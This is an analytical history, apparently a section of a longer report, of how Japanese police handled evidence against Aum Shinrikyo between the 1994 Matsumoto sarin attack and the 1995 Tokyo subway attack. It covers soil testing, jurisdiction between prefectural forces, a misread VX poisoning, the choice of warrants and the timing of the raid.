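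Chemists at the NPA's laboratory used this approach on samples from both sarin attacks. Tsunoda (2005), in *The Sarin Incidents in Japan and Mass Spectrometry*, reports that they tested water, soil, material wiped from surfaces and victims' blood, among other things, and found both sarin and its breakdown products. Matsuda (1998) reports that brain tissue from four sarin victims still yielded methylphosphonic acid after about two years in preservative. The analysts identified the acid by comparing it with an authentic sample, but they could not find the more specific compound. That compound can also be lost from soil, so a late sample may show that a nerve agent was probably there without showing which one.

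Accounts of the Kamikuishiki result differ on what the laboratory found. The National Academies name methylphosphonic acid, a breakdown product, while the Cabinet Office of Japan study names a different compound, which it calls a by-product of making sarin. The laboratory may well have found both. That would be more informative than finding methylphosphonic acid alone, because the by-product points to sarin in particular and to crude, recently made material.

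The laboratory also had help from abroad. Yuji Nakamura, the lawyer for Aum's victims, said in an interview published by Japan's Ministry of Justice that Anthony Tu, a toxicologist in the United States, had put the Japanese scientists in touch with the US Navy, which explained how to do the analysis. Nakamura thought Japan could not have managed it alone. He is not a chemist and was speaking 31 years later. He also credits the Nagano police laboratory with a result that most other accounts attribute to the NPA's laboratory. His details about Tu's role may be equally imprecise, but the need for help is plausible because the civilian laboratories lacked experience with nerve agents.

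Some of the missing knowledge probably existed in Japan. The army instructor writes that he had worked on making sarin, and the police had already consulted his school about Kono's chemicals. The army could perhaps also have advised them on residues in soil. But Tu could draw on the experience of a country with a large chemical weapons programme, and the method he passed on had presumably been tested on real samples.

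### What the match proved

The result was strong evidence that sarin had been present beside Satyan 7, but it did not prove who had made the sarin, how much remained or who had driven the vehicle in Matsumoto. To show that the sarin at both places came from the same source, chemists would have had to compare the impurities in samples from each, since different batches and methods leave different traces. Even a perfect match would have shown only where the sarin was made, not who carried out the attack.

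Aum could also explain the soil evidence by claiming that someone was gassing it. Asahara had already said so in his April 1994 sermon, so Aum had not invented the story to explain the soil. If an enemy had released sarin at Kamikuishiki, it would have left breakdown products in the ground. Impure sarin would also have left by-products of its manufacture, so even the compound named in the Cabinet Office study could not rule out such an attack. Marshall, in the article that Schreiber quotes, mentioned a rumour among journalists in early 1995 that the villagers had made the sarin themselves to incriminate Aum.

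The purchases made these explanations much less likely. Anyone framing Aum would have needed a laboratory, skilled chemists and a way to release nerve gas beside an occupied compound without being caught, and a frame-up would not explain why Aum's own company was buying the ingredients. The main objection to the purchases as evidence was that Aum might have wanted the chemicals for something harmless, but the soil findings made that unlikely. Neither piece of evidence was conclusive by itself, but together they left few innocent explanations.

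Police could also have treated Aum's claim that it was being gassed as a report of a serious crime. Officers could then have asked to examine the sick, take samples inside the buildings and look for the source. Aum might have refused, as it had refused health officials at Kameido, but it would have struggled to explain why it did not want the police to catch its alleged attackers. The risk was that a visit would have warned Aum that the police were interested in sarin.

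By 16 November the police had far better grounds for suspecting Aum than they had for suspecting Kono when they searched his house, but senior officials spent the next four months deciding when to raid Aum and for what offence.

### Where the time went

The laboratory result came 142 days after the attack. Scientific work accounts for about a third of that time.

| Period in 1994 | Approximate length | Progress | Main reason for the time taken |
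|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 3 July | 6 days | Laboratories identify sarin | No reference standard, and disbelief |
| 3 July to early August | 1 month | Detectives trace purchases to Aum while others question Kono | Tracing sales, with effort diverted to Kono |
| Early August to 7 October | 2 months | Police know of the purchases and the judges but take no soil | Fixed suspect, and slow reporting of the fumes |
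| 7 October to 16 November | 40 days | Police collect soil and chemists find sarin residue | Difficult analysis |

The delay in the two months from early August is the hardest to excuse. According to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, Kakimi says the NPA had by then realized how dangerous Aum was, so a fixation on Kono cannot explain all of the agency's failures. Kakimi also had an interest in blaming the Nagano force rather than his own bureau. Part of the delay occurred because the villagers' complaints did not reach the people who needed them until the end of September.

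But the suspicion of Kono helps to explain why nobody looked for the Kamikuishiki complaints. Detectives who thought he had mixed the poison at home had no reason to search for a factory. If the Nagano police had accepted in July that the culprit needed a well-equipped laboratory, they could have asked neighbouring forces about unexplained chemical smells and dead plants while the complaints were only weeks old. Soil collected in July or August might also have held fresher traces of sarin, making the chemists' work easier.

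Suspicion of Kono continued after the soil result. In mid-September and again in mid-November, journalists told him that the police meant to arrest him on some other charge. By December, the police were rumoured to want him in custody before New Year. He sued a local newspaper on 20 March 1995. The subway attack happened the same day and finally persuaded most people that he was innocent. Many newspapers apologised. *Kōno Yoshiyuki* describes the Nagano police as unrepentant, although a biographical note printed with his lecture says that they apologised too. Kono later toured the country speaking about press abuses, according to The Japan Times' *Falsely accused seek system to make press clean up its act* (2000).

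For nine months, people in Matsumoto who believed the newspapers thought the police had already found the culprit, so they had little reason to report an unfamiliar vehicle or person near the car park.

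## Joining evidence held by separate police forces

The soil result of 16 November 1994 went to the National Police Agency (NPA), which could not itself investigate Aum. The prefectural forces that could each held part of the case. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department (MPD), the force best able to mount a large operation, thought it had no Aum case.

### The territorial rule

The Police Act of 1954 made each prefectural force responsible for its own territory. The former NPA official 得津 writes in *日本国有鉄道改革1987年の思い出として* (2022) that Japan avoided a national police force because of its history, although the press calls for a Japanese FBI whenever a serious crime crosses prefectural borders. The MPD is Tokyo's prefectural force under a traditional name. The NPA gained investigative powers of its own only in 2022, for serious cyber cases (Jiji Press, *サイバー捜査隊、4月発足 改正警察法が成立*, 2022).

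The rule had exceptions. Officers could investigate in another prefecture if the crime was connected with their own, so the Kanagawa police could have searched Kamikuishiki for evidence about the Sakamoto family. A prefecture's public safety commission could also ask another force to lend it officers, who then worked under the requesting prefecture's direction.

The NPA had already dealt with a similar problem on the railways. Japan broke up its national railway in 1987, and 2,882 railway security officers needed a new employer. A national railway police force did not fit the police system, so the prefectural forces took over the work. But 得津 recalls that the railway companies agreed to let police officers follow suspects on trains anywhere in the country.

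By late 1994 at least four police forces had grounds to investigate Aum: Kanagawa for the Sakamoto disappearance, Nagano for the Matsumoto attack, Yamanashi for the former nurse's confinement and Miyazaki for the innkeeper's abduction. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* leaves out Miyazaki, but The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) reports that the NPA included the innkeeper's case in the search plan it drew up that November.

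The National Police Agency (NPA) wanted Tokyo's detectives to join the investigation. Kazuo Kaneko, who headed the First Investigation Division of Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) until shortly before the raids, said he had looked into Aum "secretly" after the Matsumoto sarin attack. He said the MPD could not step into other forces' cases because Aum had committed no crimes in Tokyo. Takaji Kunimatsu, the NPA's commissioner-general at the time, called jurisdiction a shackle that kept the country's police from investigating as one body. *オウム大量処刑にはたらいた国家意志* (Fujita, 2018) reprints both men's remarks, which they made to a newspaper that year.

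The MPD did need a connection with Tokyo to open a case of its own, but Yamanashi could have asked to borrow MPD detectives without one. That would have put officers from Japan's largest force under the direction of a small rural prefecture, which may help explain why it did not happen. If so, rank and habit were obstacles as well as the law.

### What each force knew

Most of the 1994 dates below come from Takashi Kakimi's book, which draws on the NPA's investigation records, so they should be more reliable than memory alone.

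| Force | Clue | When the force had it | When the NPA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanagawa | Aum badge, map of the child's grave, identity of the map's sender | November 1989 to September 1990 | Unclear; the disappearance was national news |
| Kumamoto | Forged documents in the Namino land deal | 1990 | Probably by the nationwide searches of October 1990 |
| Kanagawa | Lawyers' report that Asahara was preaching about sarin | April 1994 | Unclear |
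| Nagano | Purchases of sarin ingredients by an Aum company | July or early August 1994 | Early August 1994 |
| Nagano | A judge in an Aum case among the Matsumoto casualties | Early August 1994 | Early August 1994 |
| Kanagawa | Mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the Matsumoto attack | About August 1994 | About August 1994 |
| Kanagawa | Complaint that fumes had killed plants near Aum's Yamanashi compound | By late September 1994 | Late September 1994 |
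| Nagano and Yamanashi | Soil from beside Satyan 7 | October 1994 | 16 November 1994, with the laboratory result |
| Miyazaki | The innkeeper's account of his abduction | September 1994 | By 25 November 1994 |
| Yamanashi | Confinement of the former nurse | Unclear | By 25 November 1994 |
| MPD | Poisoning of Hiroyuki Nagaoka | 4 January 1995 | Unclear; local police suspected suicide |

The NPA had more of this evidence, and had it earlier, than the usual accounts of isolated police forces suggest. By about August, it knew about the judge, the purchases and the newsletter. Nine days after the soil result, it had a search plan based on the confinement cases in two prefectures.

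The worst delays came earlier, when information stayed inside one force. If the NPA had circulated the lawyers' April report about sarin, detectives in Nagano could have asked about Aum as soon as laboratories identified the poison in early July. They would also have had a reason to check whether any of the casualties had a dispute with the group.

The complaint about the dead plants concerned land in Yamanashi, but the NPA heard about it from the Kanagawa police, who were still investigating the Sakamoto case. Villagers had been complaining of smells since July. The Yamanashi police had the best opportunity to notice the fumes, while Kanagawa's officers had more reason to connect them with Aum.

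The army also had some useful evidence. According to the study on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office, an army helicopter unit flying over Kamikuishiki spotted a Soviet-made military helicopter at an Aum site. The army staff's intelligence department then began secretly collecting information about the group. It found that Satyan 7 had special equipment, apparently including a large scrubber, a device that cleans a chemical plant's exhaust gases. It is unclear whether the army told the police before the raids. Detectives who already knew about the purchases and the fumes would have learned from a photograph of the scrubber which building to search.

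According to Schreiber, anonymous letters blaming Aum for the Matsumoto attack also circulated among the media from the autumn of 1994. People who saw them thought the writer understood chemistry and knew the group from the inside. The letters proved little because they were anonymous, but the writer may have been a defector with technical knowledge, and the police lacked such a witness.

### The attack on Hiroyuki Nagaoka

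On 4 January 1995 Nagaoka, the head of the families' association, was walking near his home in central Tokyo when an Aum member sprayed the nerve agent VX on the back of his neck. He later told the broadcaster NHK that he had not realised what had happened, according to CityNews' *Japanese cult also used VX; survivor recounts how it felt* (2017).

About half an hour later everything looked strangely dark. He felt hot, sweated heavily and took off his clothes. His wife saw him on all fours, scratching at his neck and chest, before he passed out. He was unconscious for several days, so he could not tell the police that he had not swallowed anything. His jacket collar had blocked most of the VX, and he believed this saved his life. More than twenty years later he still had numbness on his right side and needed oxygen.

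Local police suspected a suicide attempt with pesticide because a test had apparently found Sumithion, an insecticide that officers had also taken from Yoshiyuki Kono's house. Sumithion and VX both block an enzyme that normally switches off signals from nerves to muscles and glands, so either can cause narrowed pupils, sweating and collapse. A blood test that only measures the enzyme's activity cannot show which of the two was responsible. The type of test the police relied on is unclear, but if it identified Sumithion itself, the result was wrong.

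Testing the man's jacket might have shown whether he had drunk pesticide or been attacked with VX, which his symptoms alone could not. A man who drinks pesticide may spill some down his front, but he is unlikely to get it on the back of his collar. VX evaporates slowly, so investigators had a good chance of finding it on the cloth. The NPA's laboratory had found traces of a nerve agent in soil only seven weeks earlier, and the same kind of analysis could have distinguished VX from a pesticide.

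Local officers also had good reasons to ask for the test. On New Year's Day the *Yomiuri Shimbun* had reported sarin traces near Aum's compound. Three days later one of Aum's best-known opponents collapsed with symptoms that doctors in Matsumoto would have recognised. The officers could have made the connection from the newspaper report and the victim's name, without secret intelligence.

The mistake is more striking because other parts of the MPD were already worried about sarin. Kaneko's detectives were quietly investigating Aum, and the equipment section was waiting for its chemical protection suits. The MPD had an attempted murder by Aum in Tokyo, but a police station had misread it, and Kaneko said his force had no Aum case there.

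Aum had attacked two other people with VX in the previous five weeks, on 2 and 12 December, according to the review *Chemical, Physical, and Toxicological Properties of V-Agents*. The second man died after ten days in a coma. CityNews reports that Aum members believed he was a police informant. If the police had identified VX in Nagaoka's case, they would have had reason to look for other unexplained collapses among people Aum saw as enemies.

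The MPD joined the investigation only after Aum abducted Kiyoshi Kariya on 28 February, 55 days after the attack on Nagaoka. If analysing the jacket had taken as long as collecting and testing the soil, about 40 days, the MPD would have had its own case roughly two weeks before the abduction. With a quick result, it could have joined by mid-January. Police would still have needed evidence connecting Aum with the attack before they could search, and the response to the Kobe earthquake of 17 January would also have needed officers. Even so, the police could have gained several weeks.

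The misdiagnosis still affects accounts of the case. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* calls the Kariya abduction Aum's first attack in Tokyo, but Aum had carried out an attack there at least eight weeks earlier.

### How weak clues add up

Each force could reasonably have dismissed its own clues, because many firms buy chemicals, judges live in ordinary neighbourhoods, and religious newsletters often contain strange claims. Under Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, clues that look weak separately can be strong evidence when combined.

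The method gives each clue a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the clue if Aum carried out the Matsumoto attack, divided by the probability of finding it if Aum did not. If a clue had a 50 per cent chance of turning up if Aum was guilty and a 5 per cent chance if it was innocent, the ratio would be 10.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a detective initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Aum was responsible, or odds of 1 to 999. The detective multiplies the odds by the ratio for each new clue, then converts the result back into a probability.

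| Clue | Held by | Illustrative ratio | Probability from this clue alone | Probability after adding it to those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in an Aum case among the casualties | Nagano | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Purchases of sarin ingredients | Nagano | 20 | 2% | 9% |
| Newsletter that mentioned sarin | Kanagawa | 10 | 1% | 50% |
| Sarin residue in the soil | NPA laboratory | 50 | 5% | 98% |

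With only the first three clues, the odds that Aum was guilty are 5 × 20 × 10 to 999, or about even. The soil result raises them to 50,000 to 999, a probability of about 98 per cent. On these figures, the Nagano police could have reached 9 per cent by themselves and the Kanagawa police only 1 per cent, but a detective with both files would have thought Aum as likely as not to be guilty and had good reason to order a soil test in August. The NPA had both sets of clues by about then but did not order the test until 7 October.

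Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that whether we assume Aum was guilty or innocent, finding one clue does not make another more likely. These clues are not fully independent, because a group making sarin for some other purpose would also have bought the ingredients, written about the gas and contaminated the soil. The newsletter and the soil therefore add less evidence once a detective knows about the purchases.

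If the newsletter's ratio falls from 10 to 2 for this reason, and the soil's from 50 to 10, the first three clues give a probability of about 17 per cent and all four give about 67 per cent. The clues are then much weaker evidence about Matsumoto. But this would hardly have reassured the police, because even the explanation in which Aum was innocent of the attack has it making nerve gas.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A detective who began at 1 in 10,000 would reach only 9 per cent after the first three clues and 83 per cent after the soil, even if the clues were independent. Japan had many groups and individuals who might have wanted to hurt somebody, and there is no way to determine the right starting probability for Aum before the evidence came in.

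Hindsight is harder to correct for, because anyone who knows that Aum was guilty will remember the clues that pointed to it and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere. In July 1994 detectives also had facts that seemed to point to Kono. To use a formula, they would have had to ask how likely those facts were if he was innocent, though they could still have chosen bad ratios. His early emergency call and the dead plants in his garden were about as likely if he was innocent as if he was guilty, so their ratios should have been close to 1.

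### Did police leaders ask about Aum?

Kobayashi (2025), in *The lessons learned from the Tokyo subway sarin gas terrorist attack*, places the fault above the prefectural forces. Kobayashi argues that the highest levels of the police never clearly told their intelligence department which question to answer about Aum, an instruction known as an intelligence requirement. The department therefore did not produce adequate intelligence, and the leaders could not make good decisions about prevention. On this view, hiring more collectors or analysts would not have fixed the main problem.

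Events before October 1994 fit this argument well. Kakimi's bureau did not regard Aum as dangerous in 1993, and leaders rarely ask for intelligence about a group that does not worry them. The Kanagawa police then received a warning about sarin, but nobody senior had asked for such information. If every force had been told to report anything connecting Aum with weapons, an officer would have had an obvious reason to pass the warning on, however odd it sounded.

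The soil test also supports Kobayashi's argument. On 7 October the NPA gave two forces a specific task, and they produced an answer within 40 days. The NPA was giving an order to criminal investigators, not setting a requirement for an intelligence department, but the result shows how quickly the police could get information once their leaders knew what they wanted.

The argument is weaker for the period after 16 November. By then the leaders knew that sarin had been present beside an Aum building, yet they did not search the building before the subway attack. Kobayashi could reply that they needed to know more, such as how much sarin Aum had and whether it would use the gas if it expected a raid. Press reports give this some support. According to The Asahi Shimbun, the NPA's leaders met on 15 December and judged a search premature because they did not yet understand the details. Kakimi also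 told The Japan Times, "We didn't expect an attack."

But leaders who lack details can order somebody to find them, and they can also act on what they have. A clear requirement would have helped the police find the details, but it would not have given them detectives, an offence that justified a warrant, or the willingness to take a risk. Kobayashi's explanation therefore explains better why the police understood the danger so late than why they took four months to act on it.

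### Nakamura's four barriers

Yuji Nakamura, the lawyer for Aum's victims, attributes the failure to lower-level causes, which he described as four "walls" in his interview for Japan's Ministry of Justice.

Officials were reluctant to investigate religious groups because they remembered the pre-war repression, especially of Omoto, and feared being accused of persecuting a faith. Fujita quotes two senior officers who support this account. Yukihiko Inoue, who led the Metropolitan Police Department during the 1995 investigation, said that investigating religious groups had been taboo. Katsuhiko Ikeda, then head of security in the Osaka police, said that officers had held back because Aum was labelled a religious organisation, and so lacked intelligence about it. Fujita also points out that villagers, families and lawyers had been giving the authorities specific facts for years.

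Aum's religious status best explains why police in Kanagawa were slow to act on their evidence, and the force later blamed it for delays in the Sakamoto case. It does not explain the mistake in the Nagaoka case, where police suspected suicide and did not realise they had reason to investigate Aum. Detectives in Nagano traced the chemical purchases despite Aum's religious status, though they were slow for other reasons.

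Nakamura's wall of jurisdiction explains why the MPD stayed out, and perhaps why news of the fumes took so long to reach the NPA. Yet forces did work together in the Namino searches of 1990 and when they collected the soil in 1994. Territorial limits made such cooperation slow and dependent on somebody taking charge.

Nakamura used "the wall of organisation" to mean divisions inside a single body, and he suspected that Aum had exploited these as well as the borders between forces. The clearest example is the MPD in January 1995, because Kaneko's detectives and the station handling Nagaoka's case belonged to the same force. A change in the Police Act could not have made them talk to each other. The Public Security Intelligence Agency official who interviewed Nakamura acknowledged a similar risk at the agency, where keeping secrets in strictly separate compartments could stop information from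 reaching the people who needed it.

The fourth barrier was unfamiliarity with chemical weapons, which misled the police in both Matsumoto and Tokyo. Ikeda admitted that they had worried about bombs and guns but had not treated chemical weapons as a realistic threat. This excuse became much weaker once the NPA's laboratory found sarin residue at Kamikuishiki. From then on, the police had scientists who could recognise a nerve agent, but the station dealing with Nagaoka did not think to send them his jacket.

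## Choosing an offence and deciding when to raid

The police had 124 days between the soil test result of 16 November 1994 and the subway attack. They spent that time looking for an offence to name on the warrants, gathering officers and equipment, and disagreeing about when to raid Aum, but they never decided against a raid.

Most of the detail comes from Takashi Kakimi, who headed the NPA's Criminal Affairs Bureau. After retiring in August 1996, he said almost nothing in public about the case until May 2024, when he began giving interviews to scholars, a journalist and a reporter from The Asahi Shimbun. The newspaper published his account in February 2025. Kakimi admits to mistakes, but he is describing his own decisions, and the MPD might describe events differently, especially the disagreements of March 1995.

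### Was it a crime to make sarin?

In 1994 no Japanese law made it a crime to make or possess sarin, as Fujita explains. Police could not have arrested someone just for having it. Parliament outlawed making and possessing it after the subway attack, and the ban took effect on 1 May 1995, according to *Day 41*, part of a diary of the investigation.

The gap made arrests difficult, but police could still have sought a search warrant because the evidence fitted at least two existing offences.

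One option was for the Nagano police to request a murder warrant in November over the Matsumoto attack, as they had against Yoshiyuki Kono. They could have supported it with the chemical purchases, the judge among the casualties and the sarin residue in the soil.

The other offence was preparing to commit murder, one of the charges in the Courts of Japan judgment on Asahara. A group that makes nerve gas in bulk can hardly have a peaceful use for it. But in November the police would have had to infer from the soil, the purchases and the villagers' complaints that a plant existed.

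It is unclear why the police passed over both offences. A murder warrant would have shown Aum exactly what the police suspected. It would also have required the Nagano police to tell a court that Aum was probably responsible for the Matsumoto attack, while journalists were hearing that the same force meant to arrest Kono.

Arrests were harder, because an arrest warrant requires evidence against a particular person, and nothing yet linked any individual follower to the Matsumoto attack. Officers could have seized any sarin they found as evidence, but unless they could quickly show that Aum meant to kill people with it, they might have had to leave Asahara and the chemists free.

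Prosecutors faced the same problem after the subway attack. According to Fujita, Prosecutor-General Yusuke Yoshinaga told them to apply every law they could. Seisui Kamigaki, who directed the Tokyo prosecutors' work on the case, later described the investigation as a series of steps close to breaking or evading the law. He defended the approach as the only way to protect the public and said the courts could judge the arrests afterwards.

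### Why the police looked to confinement cases

The NPA based its plan on the confinement of the former nurse in Yamanashi and the innkeeper from Miyazaki. Confinement was a crime whatever the victim or captor believed, and the police could prove it without a chemist. The innkeeper could describe how Aum had held him at Kamikuishiki. The nurse's case also fell clearly under the jurisdiction of the Yamanashi police, whose territory included the compound.

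A witness who could identify their captors might also have given the police grounds for arrests, which the soil could not. But Kakimi told The Asahi Shimbun that before 20 March the police still lacked enough evidence to arrest suspects in either case.

However, a confinement warrant might not have covered the chemical plant. Police could have asked to search the rooms where Aum had kept the victim and to seize drugs and medical records, but they would have needed another reason to open up machinery in a different building. This was probably one reason the Cabinet Office of Japan study called the legal grounds for searching every site thin.

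Police could have applied for several warrants at once, such as a confinement warrant for the living quarters and a murder warrant, based on the Matsumoto sarin attack, for Satyan 7. The murder warrant would have needed stronger evidence, but only for Satyan 7, where the evidence was strongest.

### Bekken

Okudaira describes *bekken*, or "separate case", as a notorious practice in which Japanese police obtain a warrant for a small, easily proved crime to find evidence of a more serious one. He thought it seemed prevalent throughout the Aum investigation. Police arrested more than 200 followers within a few weeks of the subway attack.

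Okudaira's objection rests on two articles of the constitution. Article 34 forbids detention without adequate cause and entitles people to know the charge against them. Article 35 protects homes and papers from searches without a warrant, which must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. These rules depend on a judge weighing the evidence before the police act. If the police show the judge a forged land document when they are really looking for a murderer, the judge does not decide whether they have adequate cause to search for the murderer.

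The Supreme Court has not set clear limits on arresting suspects on lesser charges and then questioning them about more serious crimes. In 1977 it ruled in the case of Kazuo Ishikawa, whom police had arrested and questioned about a murder in this way. Okudaira found the court reluctant to limit the practice, probably because it thought the police needed it in some cases. He argued that unlimited use would conflict with the two articles, but not that every use was unconstitutional.

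The plan to search Kamikuishiki over the nurse's confinement was a mild case of *bekken*. Confinement is a serious crime, and the police would have had a duty to investigate it even if Aum had never made sarin. But the police would not have assigned hundreds of investigators to one nurse's complaint, so the size of the operation revealed its real purpose. Okudaira's objection applies more strongly to the Namino raids of 1990, if the forged documents really were a pretext for investigating the Sakamoto case.

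Applying for a warrant based on the Matsumoto murders would have avoided the objection. A court could then have decided whether the soil, the purchases and the judge's illness justified a search. If the court had refused, the police would at least have learned what further evidence they needed.

### The November plan and the December meeting

On 25 November, nine days after the soil result, Kakimi's bureau drew up a two-stage plan involving 600 investigators in total. Police would use the nurse's confinement as grounds for a search within two to three months, then use the innkeeper's as grounds for a wider one. Even if the plan had gone smoothly, officers would not have entered the compound until late January or February.

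The two stages were a weakness because a first search over the nurse would have warned Aum that the police were coming and given it time to hide anything the first warrant did not cover, as it had hidden its military equipment before the Namino raids.

On 15 December Kakimi discussed the plan with Takaji Kunimatsu, the NPA's commissioner-general, and the heads of its Security Bureau and an investigation division. After an hour they concluded that a search was premature because they did not yet understand the details. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* gives further reasons for the delay. Officers who entered a sarin plant might die. The police would need protective clothing from the Defense Agency (now the defence ministry) and would have to consult prosecutors. The NPA also wanted experienced detectives from Tokyo, but thought that Aum had committed no crime there.

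The first of Aum's two VX attacks that month had taken place in Tokyo thirteen days earlier. The Courts of Japan judgment records that the victim was 82 and needed 61 days of treatment. The second victim was dying in hospital in Osaka Prefecture when the officials met. The police did not know that either man had been poisoned with nerve agent, so the officials could not weigh these attacks against the risks of a raid.

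Around the end of December, Asahara told a senior follower that if about a hundred people died in strange ways, nobody would criticise Aum any more. He suggested a quota of roughly one a week. While the officials treated delay as the cautious choice, Aum was planning to kill more of its critics.

### The *Yomiuri* report of 1 January

On New Year's Day the *Yomiuri Shimbun* published much of what the police knew, and Aum's leaders were among its readers. According to the Courts of Japan judgment, the newspaper reported that soil from Kamikuishiki contained sarin residue and that the smell there had occurred about twelve days after the Matsumoto attack. It also reported that the Nagano and Yamanashi police were jointly investigating a connection and concentrating on purchases of the chemicals.

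Asahara expected a search, so he ordered followers to stop the plant, disguise it as a shrine, and destroy or hide the sarin and the chemicals for making it. They covered machinery with a large image of the god Shiva. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan study, Aum was storing about 20 litres of sarin, along with VX and other illegal substances. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the doctor who did much of the work, recalled not sleeping for the first three days. He took over after the chemist Masami Tsuchiya poisoned himself while neutralising the sarin. Nakagawa had expected the press to find out eventually, but not so soon.

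The study reports that some police wanted to raid at once and others wanted more evidence first. The case for waiting had been much stronger in December, when Aum did not know about the soil test and the police could hope to gather evidence without alarming the group. After 1 January, waiting gave Aum more time to clean up.

The clean-up took until about the end of February, so a raid in the first days of January would have found much of the stock. A raid later that month might have caught followers destroying it, but it would have been dangerous because officers could have met people hurriedly handling open containers of nerve agent.

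The report harmed the investigation but probably also saved lives. Aum destroyed most of its sarin and never restarted the plant. Nakagawa secretly kept one container of an ingredient because it had been hard to make, and Aum used it in March to produce a small, impure batch for the subway attack. 神, the MPD equipment officer who collected some of the liquid at Kasumigaseki station, thought purer sarin would have killed many more people.

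### The earthquake and the elections

The Kobe earthquake of 17 January killed more than 5,500 people. According to the Courts of Japan judgment, Asahara believed that it had made the police abandon a raid they were about to carry out.

He was probably mistaken, since the officials had set no date in December and the November plan did not call for a search before late January. The emergency may still have delayed preparations by occupying police and troops. His belief did more damage than any delay, because Aum's leaders concluded that a big enough disaster could stop a raid, and they acted on that idea in March.

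Local elections were due across Japan in April. On 16 March the magazine *Shukan Shincho* quoted an unnamed security official as saying that police were preparing a major raid. The magazine expected the raid after the elections, probably by early May. Schreiber includes this article in a survey of the press coverage that year. The official may have been misinformed or trying to mislead Aum. Kakimi did not include elections among the reasons for delay he gave The Asahi Shimbun, and the NPA had chosen an earlier date well before the article appeared.

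### The February plan and the Kariya abduction

On 24 February Kakimi's bureau decided to go ahead with the raid in early March, using about 3,000 investigators, five times as many as in the November plan. Four days later Aum abducted Kiyoshi Kariya.

Kariya was 68 and managed a notary's office in Tokyo. His younger sister had given Aum about 60 million yen (roughly $600,000), and its members were pressing her to renounce the world and hand over everything else, including the building that housed the office. She went into hiding on 24 February. Jiji Press' *Aum Shinrikyo Victim's Son Wants Continued Remorse* (2025) reports that senior members seized Kariya to find out where she was.

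According to the Courts of Japan judgment, followers pushed Kiyoshi Kariya into a van at about 4.30 p.m. on 28 February while he shouted for help. Half an hour later, his sister telephoned Aum to say that she would not join. The abductors heard about the call but kept him, because they still did not know where she was and would not release him without an order from Asahara. They drugged him, drove him to Kamikuishiki and questioned him. He died from the effects of the anaesthetic at about 11 a.m. the next day, and they burned his body.

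A raid in early March could not have saved Kariya, but the police did not know he was dead. They had to assume Aum might be holding him against his will, which was a more urgent reason to search than the confinement of people who had since gone free. They suspected Aum immediately, and by the evening of 1 March the local police station had telephoned the group to ask whether it knew anything.

The abduction brought in the MPD, which now had a victim and witnesses in its own territory. It also provided better evidence. Police seized the van and found fingerprints that seemed to belong to people involved, as the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported on 16 March.

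On 24 February, before the abduction, the bureau had decided to raid in early March, but it did not do so. The MPD brought more officers and a stronger case, but its arrival also created a second headquarters with its own priorities. Under the bureau's original plan, police would have entered Kamikuishiki about two weeks before the subway attack.

### Was 22 March a fixed date?

On 17 March officials from the NPA and the MPD effectively agreed to search on 22 March, Kakimi told The Asahi Shimbun. But the MPD wanted to search Aum's Tokyo premises early, while the NPA wanted to search Tokyo and Kamikuishiki at the same time.

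Each side had a reasonable argument. Kariya had disappeared in Tokyo, and the MPD could hardly delay searching the premises there for long. But searching in Tokyo first would have warned the followers at Kamikuishiki, where police expected to find the chemicals.

Senior investigators met again on 19 March and could not settle the date. Kakimi intended to report to Kunimatsu and finalise the arrangements on 20 March, but Aum attacked the subway during that morning's rush hour before he could do so.

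*Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* treats 22 March as the scheduled date of the raid, but Kakimi's more detailed account does not quite support this. The police had a working date but no final order. Their preparations suggest that they took the date seriously. An instructor at the army's chemical school, who later wrote the Cabinet Office of Japan study, came home on the night of 17 March to a telephone message telling him to report for duty the next day. The school took 400 masks and protective suits to an army base near Tokyo. At about 10 a.m. on 19 March, 400 riot police arrived, and the instructors spent half a day teaching them about nerve agents. The instructors whispered to one another that the police must be about to search for sarin.

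The MPD's own 64 suits arrived on 18 March, nearly nine months after the Matsumoto attack that prompted the order. The wait for them cannot explain the delay to the raid, because the army was able to lend more than six times as many within two days. The police had consulted the chemical school in the summer, so they knew whom to ask. An earlier loan would have needed the Defense Agency's agreement, but the training took only half a day.

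Sources also differ on the offence named in the warrant. The review gives it as kidnapping and manslaughter, while 神 writes that police searched on suspicion of Kariya's unlawful arrest and confinement. 神's version is more plausible, because the police had no body and could not yet show that Kariya had died.

### How Aum saw the raid coming

Aum could tell that a raid was likely even without a spy. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* had published the soil result, and the March issue of the magazine *Takarajima 30* raised the suspicion that Aum was making sarin in Satyan 7. The local police had telephoned Aum to ask about Kariya. After the report about the van on 16 March, leaders hid rifle parts and gave some of the abductors electric shocks to erase their memories of the crime.

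Aum also watched the reporters. Soon after midnight on 18 March, at a dinner in an Aum-run restaurant in Tokyo, Asahara told senior followers that "X-day" seemed to be coming. He reminded Yoshinobu Aoyama, Aum's lawyer, of a remark that the press was behaving as it had before the Namino raids. Any reporters who gathered outside Aum's buildings to await a search would have confirmed to Aum that their sources expected one.

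Some police officers belonged to Aum. Kakimi's book says that the MPD had six followers in its ranks, and the review concludes that a tip-off is possible. In March 1997 The Japan Times reported that prosecutors had indicted one of them, Toshiyuki Kosugi, for allegedly leaking information about the raid to Aum's leaders. Kosugi had also confessed to shooting Kunimatsu on 30 March 1995, but investigators could not find the gun he said he had thrown into a river, and police sources did not consider his testimony reliable.

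Public information was enough to persuade Aum's leaders that they had little time, though a leak may have made them more certain. Asahara spoke of "X-day" within hours of the meeting that effectively chose 22 March, which is suspicious, but the *Yomiuri* report on the van had appeared two days before he spoke and would explain his alarm just as well. He said only that the day seemed to be near, and the Courts of Japan judgment does not describe him as knowing the date.

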